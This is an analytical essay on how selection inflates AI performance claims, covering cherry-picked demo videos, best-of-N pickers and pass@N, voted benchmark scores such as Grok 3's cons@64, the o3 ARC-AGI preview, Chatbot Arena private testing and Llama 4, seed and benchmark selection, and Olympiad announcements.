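Under the FTC's endorsement guides, an advertiser that features one customer's result and implies that other customers can expect the same needs evidence that the result is typical. Otherwise, it must clearly state what customers generally achieve. The guides are about testimonials, but a product video chosen from 50 attempts raises the same problem.

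The National Advertising Division (NAD) asked whether the Gemini video accurately depicted the model's performance, according to Advanced Television's *Google unlists Gemini capabilities video* (2024). The NAD is an industry body that reviews advertising claims and can refer companies that don't cooperate to the FTC. Google responded by unlisting the video, nine months after the launch, so that people would see it only together with the blog post explaining how Google had made it. The NAD therefore never ruled on whether the video was misleading. BBB National Programs, which runs the NAD, announced that it would treat the claims as though the NAD had recommended discontinuing them, and Google said it was pleased to accept this.

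In April 2025 the National Advertising Division found that Apple had advertised a set of AI features as "available now" when some of them were not, and recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple had by then withdrawn a commercial showing a more capable version of its assistant Siri that customers still couldn't use. The company disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations.

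The FTC has found it easier to act on a number than on a video, because a regulator can test a stated accuracy rate, while a product video usually gives no success rate to check. Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had developed it mainly on academic writing, and that independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than chance. An order made final in August 2025 bars Workado from making such accuracy claims without reliable evidence. None of these cases settled how many failed attempts an advertiser has to mention.

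## Software choosing the output: best-of-N inside the system and in benchmark scores

In most of the cases so far, a person chose what the public saw, but software can also make that choice, as CLIP did when it ranked 512 DALL·E images for each caption. The system makes N attempts at a request, and a picker selects the one that the user or benchmark receives. This can make the system much better or merely raise its score, depending on what information the picker has.

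### How a program picks

The most dependable software for picking an output is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. As *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation* (2026) notes, a checker can certify only a formally specified statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement means what it should.

For code, the picker can run each attempt and discard those that fail a set of tests. Wrong programs sometimes pass, which limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose 10% of a system's attempts are correct, and that all of the correct attempts and 5% of the wrong ones pass the tests. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 100 correct and 45 wrong ones will pass. A picker that chooses among these at random is right 69% of the time, and making more attempts won't change that, although the system's pass@50 is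 99.5%. If only 1% of attempts are correct, about 10 correct and 50 wrong ones pass, and the picker is right 17% of the time.

When an answer can't be checked by running code, developers often use a scoring model, trained on graded examples to predict how good an answer is, or ask a language model to choose. Both methods can handle essays and pictures, but they make mistakes, and a larger N adds more wrong answers that they could select by mistake.

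In majority voting, the system answers the question N times and returns the most common answer, without judging any of them. This suits questions with short answers, since no two essays or programs are likely to match. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A vote among 64 attempts will be right practically every time. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will be right only about a third of the time, and with 1,000 attempts only about 4% of the time.

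In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) compared how well several pickers chose from the same five programs, which Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized model, wrote for each problem in a programming benchmark. The table covers 2,888 sets of five programs. A perfect picker chooses a correct program whenever there is one, so its score is pass@5.

| Picker | Correct | Wrong first programs it replaced with right ones | Right first programs it replaced with wrong ones |
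|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the first program) | 72.3% | – | – |
| A smaller language model from another family | 74.3% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests that the AI wrote | 75.0% | 80 | 2 |
| A language model from the same family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests supplied with the problem | 80.5% | 235 | 0 |
| Perfect picker | 84.1% | 339 | 0 |

When a language model chose among the five programs, it corrected many wrong answers but also spoiled many right ones. Choosing with tests that the AI wrote did almost no harm, but at least one of the five programs passed those tests on only 36% of the problems. Choosing with the public tests worked best, gaining 8.1 of the 11.7 points available, but those tests are close to an answer key. Hu checked only 50 of the 1,055 problems for overlap between the public tests and the hidden tests that decide the grade, and treats 80.5% as an upper limit for a real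 product.

The results were worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model gave the same answer all five times in 88% of cases, so even a perfect picker would have raised its score only from 47.6% to 50.7%. Majority voting lowered it to 46.0%.

A reader needs to know how often the N candidates included a good answer, how often the software picked it, and how good the returned answers were. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation* recommends measuring all three separately. For agents that may retry a failed task once, *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that most of the remaining room for improvement was in choosing between attempts rather than making more of them.

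### When best-of-N is a real capability

Best-of-N is a real capability if the software that picks the answer works without knowing the right one and the company ships it with the product. The customer then gets the better answer and pays for N attempts. If the answer is picked using the answer key, the score is pass@N, which shows only that a good answer was among the N, and the customer would still have to find it.

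A benchmark score can also come from a system that chooses among its attempts without seeing the answers but that customers can't use. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, using the equivalent of 256 attempts and a scoring model that chose among them without access to the answers. Anthropic plotted the scoring model, majority voting and pass@N as separate lines, and stated that the newly released model didn't offer this method of sampling and selection. The score was good evidence of what Anthropic could build, but not of what customers would get at release.

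The answer key can also enter a test through feedback on a model's answers. At the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models submit up to 999 answers to each question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The models' average score rose 25.2 points above the score from their first submissions when the software showed whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

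Even the smaller gain depended on the answer key, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of their benchmarks. On a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

The researchers wanted to avoid underestimating the models. They argue that evaluators should report scores across a range of computing budgets, because a single small budget can hide what a model can do. Feedback is also realistic for some tasks, since someone who breaks into a computer network knows it worked. Someone asking a medical question usually gets no such signal, so a score obtained with feedback could greatly overstate how well the model would do for them.

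### Sixteen images against one

Mistakes by the software that picks the output can reverse the result of a comparison. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth*, Bhatnagar (2026) asked whether choosing among many images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium could match a single image from the same model after further training with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded images that an automatic checker accepted as matching the prompt.

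Bhatnagar wrote down the main test before generating any test images. The 398 prompts asked for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions. To pick an image, the system asked a vision-language model, which can read both text and images, whether each one showed what the prompt described, and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". Two other programs then judged the chosen image, which counted as correct only if both accepted it.

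| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One image, ordinary model | 41.2% |
| Best of 16, AI picker | 58.8% |
| Best of 32, AI picker | 60.3% |
| One image, further-trained model | 68.0% |
| Best of 16, perfect picker | 75.6% |
| Best of 16 from the further-trained model, AI picker | 77.8% |

The AI picker's choice from 16 images scored 17.5 points higher than a single image from the ordinary model and 9.3 points lower than a single image from the further-trained one. Doubling the number of images to 32 added only 1.5 points. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of the prompts, so the picker chose a wrong image for more than a fifth of the prompts that had a correct one.

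The perfect picker chose outputs using the judges' verdicts, which a customer's software would not have. A developer who reported its score could truthfully say that the ordinary model, given 16 attempts, beat the further-trained one. But a customer using the best available picker would find that the further-trained model did better.

People who looked at the images also preferred the further-trained model, but by a smaller margin. In two checks, they rated the AI picker's choices 5.5 and 6.5 points behind. One of the automatic judges, a vision-language model like the picker, rated the two practically equal on the images from the first check. It accepted 35% of the picker's wrong choices, compared with 19% of the further-trained model's wrong images, because the picker had already selected the wrong images that a similar model was most likely to accept. A developer whose grader resembles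 the picker will therefore tend to overrate best-of-N, even if neither has the answer key.

The average also combines two kinds of prompt with very different results. About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. For these, a person looking through eight images from the ordinary model found a correct one 52% of the time, while a single image from the further-trained model was correct 92% of the time. For the other prompts, a person needed about three images from the ordinary model to match a single image from the further-trained model.

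Generating 16 images and choosing the best took 28.7 seconds of computing per prompt, against 1.75 seconds for one image. The further training took about 2,000 hours on a graphics chip, and Bhatnagar estimates that it would save that much computing time after about 267,000 prompts. Choosing among many images is therefore better for somebody who wants a few hundred pictures, while the training is better for a large image service.

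### OpenAI's o3 preview

The best-known dispute over the number of attempts began on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI previewed its o3 model with results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

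The foundation has since revised its cost estimates to $26 per puzzle at the lower setting and $4,560 at the higher. Each of the 12 or so extra puzzles that o3 solved with 1,024 samples therefore cost about $38,000. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

ARC Prize defended the result as a breakthrough, arguing that no amount of extra computing would have taken GPT-4 to such a score. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had scored 5%. o3 also made most of its gain with only six samples. The foundation published the sample counts, the costs and the fact that OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. OpenAI hadn't explained how the system turned its samples into an answer, so ARC Prize could only guess that another model evaluated them.

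Customers never received this system. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less computing power for each question and no direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released model scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium one.

The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, took the lower scores as a reason not to trust OpenAI's presentations until outsiders have checked them. ARC Prize had run the December test itself, so the lower scores don't show that the original ones were false, but they do show that livestream viewers couldn't tell how well the eventual product would perform.

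At the high setting, the released o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles before ARC Prize stopped the test, and 82% of those were right. Easy puzzles tended to finish first, so ARC Prize kept the figure off its leaderboard and warned readers not to rely on it, though 82% looks close to the December result. If the missing answers had counted as wrong, the score would have been about 30%.

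Later models have overtaken the preview. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* lists a best score of 99% on the same benchmark and 96% on its harder successor, on which the released o3 scored below 3%. The preview was a fair indication of what AI would soon be able to do, but a poor guide to the released o3.

### Grok 3 and the 64-sample vote

Two months later, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 with results from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a score of 93.3%, labelled "cons@64", meaning that the model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was graded.

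xAI's comparison set the voted scores of Grok 3 and a smaller version against OpenAI's o3-mini, whose score came from a single attempt. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives these figures:

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not given |

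Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini both beat o3-mini when they had 64 attempts and it had one. When each model had one attempt, o3-mini beat both, and Grok 3 mini beat Grok 3. An OpenAI employee publicly objected to the comparison. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with one another.

OpenAI had used the same methods. When it introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported 74% on the 2024 AIME with one sample, 83% with a vote among 64 samples and 93% when a program ranked 1,000 samples, according to the tutorial *Reasoning & test-time compute*. But it published all three figures, so readers could see how much of the score came from the extra attempts.

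Choosing an answer by vote doesn't require the answer key, so Grok 3's 93.3% was a real result for a system that uses voting. It was wrong to compare it with the result of a system that hadn't used it. xAI also invited users to press a button marked "Think" without stating how many attempts it would run.

Third-party comparisons can also mix scores obtained by different methods. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lists GPQA scores of 84.8% for Claude, 84.6% for Grok 3 and 79.7% for o3-mini. Claude's score came from parallel attempts, Grok 3's from a 64-sample vote and o3-mini's from its high-effort setting. The report stated these methods, but readers can't tell from the three scores which model was best.

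### Anthropic's "high compute" scores

Anthropic published two sets of scores for its Claude 4 models in May 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults. Opus 4 scored 72.5% under the standard method and 79.4% under the method Anthropic called "high compute". Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%, respectively.

According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, the system made several attempts in parallel and discarded any that broke the software project's existing tests. An internal scoring model then chose one of the rest. Anthropic stated that the system used no information from the hidden tests that decide the grade, so this was a legitimate way to choose an output. But the company didn't disclose how many attempts the system made or how much the extra seven points cost.

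Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the presentation "arguably misleading" because users had no access to that version of the models. In Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), Lambert also gave the company's method some credit. A scoring model chose the answers, so users would benefit from the same system if Anthropic sold it, which wouldn't be true of a pass@10 score. Lambert suggests three fair ways to compare models:

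- use the settings that customers get;
- use the peak setting for every model;
- publish the computing used per question and compare models that used similar amounts.

Someone who reuses a score may leave out a label that was given in an appendix. Anthropic's product page *The best AI for developers* advertised 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified with the caption "Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads on SWE-bench Verified". Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* attributes that figure to a system for combining attempts. Augment Code, which sells coding tools, decided against such methods, even simpler ones like majority voting, because they cost too much for everyday use at the prices of the time.

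### How far laboratories' own scores can be trusted

To test whether developers routinely inflate their scores, Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published GPQA score with results from Epoch's own controlled runs. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
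| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

The published scores were higher in six of the eight cases, but by an average of only 0.7 points across all eight. Epoch noted that developers could have raised their scores by voting among many samples, but it found no evidence that they had. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

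The check would have caught a 16-point gain like the one that voting gave Grok 3 on the mathematics exam. It would probably have missed a small one, because Epoch's margins of error made only differences of about four to six points or more significant. It also covers only one model per developer and one closely watched benchmark. It is good evidence that developers reported their ordinary headline scores on GPQA honestly, and it doesn't contradict the disputes, which concerned special settings and unequal comparisons.

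### Parallel attempts and cost in later releases

Some companies have dealt with the problem by selling the expensive version. Lambert expected Anthropic to follow OpenAI's o1-pro and Google's Gemini Deep Think, which use extra computing on each question. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 together with Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel. Scientific American reported that on Humanity's Last Exam, Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools, and Heavy scored 44.4%. Heavy was sold under its own name, so its score described a product customers could buy and not just a laboratory setting.

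ARC Prize made cost a required part of its results after the o3 preview, and its newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, also counts the actions a system takes in each task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions that OpenAI's 2026 model took to complete each level with the number that people took. A system that tried everything until something worked could get the same completion score as one that worked out the rules, but it would need far more actions. ARC Prize found that once leading models have worked out the rules of an environment, they generally use about as many actions as a person does.

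xAI's own tables have changed too. For the launch of Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it compared four models on ten benchmarks and gave each rival its best self-reported or publicly available score. Rivals had the top score on seven of the ten, according to the blog post Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026). Taking each rival's best available score is also a form of selection, but here it works against the company doing the selecting. It still doesn't make the comparison equal, since the best score for one model may come from a single attempt and the best for another from many.

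## Choosing which model version and which benchmark to publish

A comparison is unfair if one developer tested 20 versions of its model and published the best score while its rivals tested one, even if every model got one attempt per question. Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions, which differ in their final training data or settings, or only in the random numbers used in training. Picking the highest scorer is a sensible way to choose which one to release, but its score is usually partly luck, which won't carry over to customers' use.

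Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on 500 questions each, and each version would answer 70% correctly in the long run. The scores will vary with a standard deviation of about two points, so the best of the ten will score about 73% on average. If the developer publishes only that score, it will overstate the model's accuracy by about three points. With 5,000 questions, the overstatement would be about one point. It is also smaller when all the versions answer the same questions, because versions of one model tend to get the same ones wrong. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and they can partly correct for it if they know how many versions were tested.

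### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-documented dispute over private versions concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors bring their own questions, so developers can't train on a fixed answer key. Companies often quote their Arena ranking when they launch a model.

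Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength, θ. The probability that model A beats model B is

θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B)

The published score is 1,000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ, so a model 400 points ahead of another should win ten votes for every one it loses. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, a 50-point lead 57%, and a 10-point lead 51.4%. A user would hardly notice a 10-point difference, but on a crowded leaderboard it can put models several places apart.

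The ratings are noisy because each model gets a limited number of votes. For well-matched models, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### Meta's 27 private versions

A company can test an unreleased model on Arena under a code name, see the result privately and then decide whether to release it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few large companies used this to test many versions at once and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose language models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said they started investigating Arena when visitors seemed to be seeing a Cohere model less often than its rivals. When they asked the organisers about it in November 2024, they learned that some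 companies were testing several versions privately.

To find out who was doing this, the team collected random Arena battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. A model called "kronus" named Meta 73 times. The team counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta versions appeared on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that can read images. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them and a few identifications rest on a single answer. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* as published at NeurIPS no longer names Meta, and instead describes "one provider" that tested 27 versions before making public one model, which ranked second.

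The team found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test this way. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

### How many points private testing is worth

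In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small Cohere model to Arena twice without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. Those versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

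Arena objected that the two identical copies had overlapping error margins, and it is right that the 17-point gap between them is unremarkable. With margins of about 20 points either way, two equal models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. This also means that a difference of five places on the leaderboard can be pure luck. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is harder to attribute to chance, since equal models would differ that much only about 3% of the time, but it is still only one pair.

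The team also simulated how much testing more versions raises the best score. In a summary of their findings, they wrote that testing ten versions raises it by about 100 points, but in the main text and the appendix they gave about 50 points for 20 versions. These figures can't both be right, because testing more versions can't bring a smaller gain under the same assumptions. In its reply, Arena objected to a figure of "100+ points" from the paper's original plot, so the higher figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, and 50 points for 20 versions is the one to use.

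Arena rejected the simulation, arguing that its result depends almost entirely on how much the versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

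Arena's 11 points are the gain from luck. Singh and colleagues also estimate this gain in their appendix, at nearly 18 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, but they used the upper bound √(2 ln N), and the exact figure is about 14. Their 50-point gain, by contrast, comes from versions that really differ in quality, so most of it is an improvement that would remain after any number of new votes.

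If the versions' true ratings follow a bell curve, we can calculate how much of the winner's lead is real. The table shows the average gain from publishing the best of 20 versions when each has received 3,000 votes.

| Standard deviation of the versions' true ratings | Total gain in points | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical versions) | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
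| 20 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 3.6 |

The more the versions differ, the less of the gain from picking the best one is due to luck. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their private versions differ, so the researchers had to guess, as Arena pointed out.

When a company publishes the best of several versions, the part of the gain that comes from picking a better model, rather than a lucky score, isn't a distortion if the company releases that version, because users get the better model. It is still unfair to a rival that tested and submitted only one version. Suppose company A's versions average 1,200 points with a standard deviation of 20, and company B's average 1,220. If A publishes the best of 20, it will rank about 17 points above a typical single submission from B, even though B's models are better on average.

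The gain is also only in winning Arena votes and may not carry over to other work. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, replacing none, 30% or 70% of the ordinary training examples with data from Arena. They compared each copy with one of Meta's models on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The share of wins rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that the 500-prompt test used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between this test and Arena's human rankings, but a test can rank existing models correctly and still overstate the gain for a model trained on similar prompts.

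Private versions also bring in more of this training data, because a company that runs its own model sees the prompts visitors send to it. When Cohere went from one version on Arena to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

### The Llama 4 version that nobody could download

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but the Llama 4 model that reached second place on Arena's leaderboard was a different one, which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Meta's launch announcement advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" alongside the capabilities of the downloadable model. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes the announcement and a statement that Arena's organisers published about the ranked model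 on 8 April.

Arena's organisers wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to change their rules. They also added the downloadable version to Arena, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the experimental version's appeal came from how its answers looked. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when Arena adjusted for presentation style.

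Arena's rules at the time did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had included "experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not explained that the score didn't apply to the model people could download. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a start-up, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

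Choosing the best version separately for each benchmark inflates results far more than choosing one version for all of them. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions and five benchmarks, and scores vary independently with a standard deviation of two points. The version with the best overall average will score about 1.4 points above the typical average. If the developer instead reports the best version on each benchmark, the average will be about 3.1 points too high, and no single version will have the advertised set of scores. The *Guardian* gained a similar advantage by assembling one article from the best parts of eight GPT-3 essays.

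### What Arena changed, and what it didn't

The table compares the five main recommendations from Singh and colleagues with Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which Arena last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permanently publish the score of every version tested | Companies get the results of unreleased versions privately and can withdraw a version during testing |
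| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies can test several versions if Arena has capacity, with no stated limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena can retire a model that is no longer available, or that newer or cheaper and better models have overtaken, with no equal shares |
| Show visitors the pairs of models whose relative strength is least certain | Public models usually have equal chances, with extra exposure for new and leading ones |
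| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Only the last recommendation is fully in place. Arena has also made changes to address the Maverick case and the effect of luck. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Once testing of an already public model has begun, the company can't stop it, even if the test is going badly.

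If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until "enough" new votes have come in. Arena doesn't define "enough", although in its 2025 reply it proposed 2,000 new votes for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. It also doesn't say whether it drops the earlier votes, which inflate the score if the company chose the version that did best in them partly by luck. If 20 identical versions each had 3,000 votes, the highest score would be about 12 points too high. Adding 2,000 new votes would reduce the error only to about 7 points, while counting only the new votes would remove it.

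Collecting new votes doesn't fix the unequal number of versions that companies test. Arena says it keeps other scores private so that people can try every model on the leaderboard and check its result for themselves. LMArena also argues that testing unreleased models gives the public an early say in how they develop. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones. Arena could publish the number of versions each company tested before a release, as Singh and colleagues also asked, and still protect companies' plans. The April 2026 policy doesn't require this.

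### Choosing the luckiest random seed

A developer can produce many versions of a model without changing its design. Training uses random numbers, for example to set the model's starting values, and a number called the seed determines those numbers. Training with ten different seeds gives ten slightly different models, and the developer can report the best one.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much this inflates results on 1,965 datasets made up of ordinary tables of rows and columns. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a fraudulent payment, above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For random forests, which combine many decision trees built partly at random, reporting the best seed instead of the average raised the AUC by these amounts:

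| Seeds tried | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.026 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of seeds adds about 0.01. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives the same model whatever the seed, gained nothing. Even a gain as small as 0.016 can easily change which of two similar methods looks better. Roth found that switching to a different seed, without picking the best one, reversed the order of two methods about 10% of the time. The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. A separate experiment in the same paper found a gain of 0.045 for the best of ten seeds.

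The gain is largest on small datasets, where scores are noisiest. In a third experiment, picking the best of ten seeds added 0.137 with 50 rows of data, 0.059 with 2,000, 0.007 with 5,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. The sudden drop after 2,000 rows is probably not due to size alone, because chance variation should fall by little more than a third between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, and Roth used a different group of datasets for the larger sizes.

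Roth's results also support the explanation of the Arena dispute, because choosing among seeds is like choosing among identical Arena submissions, while choosing among configurations is like choosing among versions that differ. In another experiment, Roth tried ten configurations, including different types of model, and chose the one that did best on the test data. On small datasets this inflated scores about as much as choosing among seeds. With 100,000 rows, the gain from choosing a seed had shrunk to 0.003, but the gain from choosing a configuration was still 0.035, because some configurations really were better.

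These experiments don't cover language models. Training a large one from scratch 100 times would cost far too much, but developers can repeat the cheaper final stages of training with different seeds and settings.

### Choosing the benchmark

A developer with only one version of a model can still choose which tests to report. Suppose an independent tester runs two equally good models on 20 benchmarks. Each will lead on about ten of them by chance. Either developer can publish only the benchmarks where its own model won, and every number in the table will be true. Even a model with only a 30% chance of leading on each benchmark has a 76% chance of leading on at least five of the 20, and its developer can report only those in a launch announcement.

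A model's scores often differ between benchmarks because of real differences in ability as well as chance. It may be good at mathematics and bad at following long instructions, for example. If only the strong results are published, repeating those tests won't reveal the selection, because the scores will come out much the same.

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how far cherry-picking can go in forecasting, where methods predict future values, such as next month's sales, from past ones. Papers that introduce a new forecasting method typically test it on three to six datasets. The researchers ran 13 methods on 13 datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13.

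| Datasets reported | Methods that could come first | Methods that could come in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

Choosing which three datasets to report could make 12 of the 13 methods look like one of the three best. Informer, a method built on the same type of neural network as language models, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but a careful choice of up to five datasets would put it first. ETS, a much older statistical method, had one of the two best median ranks and was much more consistent, but a researcher could make Informer look better by leaving out datasets.

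These percentages are upper limits on what a determined cherry-picker could do, and they don't measure how often anyone does it. Roque and colleagues also use "cherry-picking" for any selection of a few unrepresentative datasets, even a random selection. An honest researcher who happens to choose four convenient datasets can mislead readers just as badly, but is less likely to choose the four that most favor the new method.

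Choosing datasets selectively can make even a useless idea look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) tests a deliberately silly way of comparing two series, such as heartbeat recordings, that ignores the first quarter of each. This method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets that the researchers picked from a public collection, but it was no better on the collection as a whole. The researchers point out that outsiders usually can't tell whether someone chose datasets before or after seeing the results.

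Developers can also choose the scoring method that favors their model. Roth compared two standard methods on 100 datasets using six common measures of accuracy, and on 31% of the datasets the winner depended on the measure. A company can alter the benchmark itself, too. Reiter (2025) recounts that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. Reiter attributes the gap to OpenAI's changes to the benchmark. He accepts that such changes can be reasonable, but suspects that OpenAI picked the ones that suited its models. He offers no proof of the motive, but scores on an altered benchmark aren't comparable with anyone else's, whatever the reason.

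Selective reporting is easier to spot in a field with a standard set of tests, because readers can see which ones are missing. AI companies have no agreed set, so the best clue is often a company's previous announcement. If a company reported a benchmark for its last model but not its new one, the benchmark may have become too easy, or the new model may have done badly on it. Readers can often tell which by checking whether rivals still report the benchmark and how close their scores are to the maximum.

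## Choosing which solved problems to announce: mathematics and science

Failed attempts don't affect whether a computer-checked proof is correct. If a company tries its model on 1,000 open problems in mathematics and announces only the ten it solves, those ten proofs are still correct. A high benchmark score, by contrast, can be the result of luck.

Selection distorts what people infer about the system. Someone who reads about ten solved problems can't tell whether the model solves one problem in two or one in 100, how much its failures cost, or whether the ten were much easier than the rest. A mathematician deciding whether to spend $500 trying the model on her own problem needs to know all of that.

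### An Olympiad team that can withdraw

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had earned a gold-medal score, 35 out of 42 points, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google's score was officially certified, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), while OpenAI arranged its own grading.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and a former gold medallist, responded on Mastodon by imagining changes to the rules for the human teams. The students might get days instead of hours, or the team leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form. The leader might also collect all six students' answers and submit only the best or, if none was good enough, withdraw without revealing that the team had taken part. Tao argued that students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might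 win gold under these.

Suppose each of the six has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, and the leader can recognise a correct answer. The team then solves it 74% of the time. If the leader quietly withdraws the other 26% of the time, every answer the judges see is right. Choosing the best of six answers makes the team better at solving problems, but withdrawing only hides its failures.

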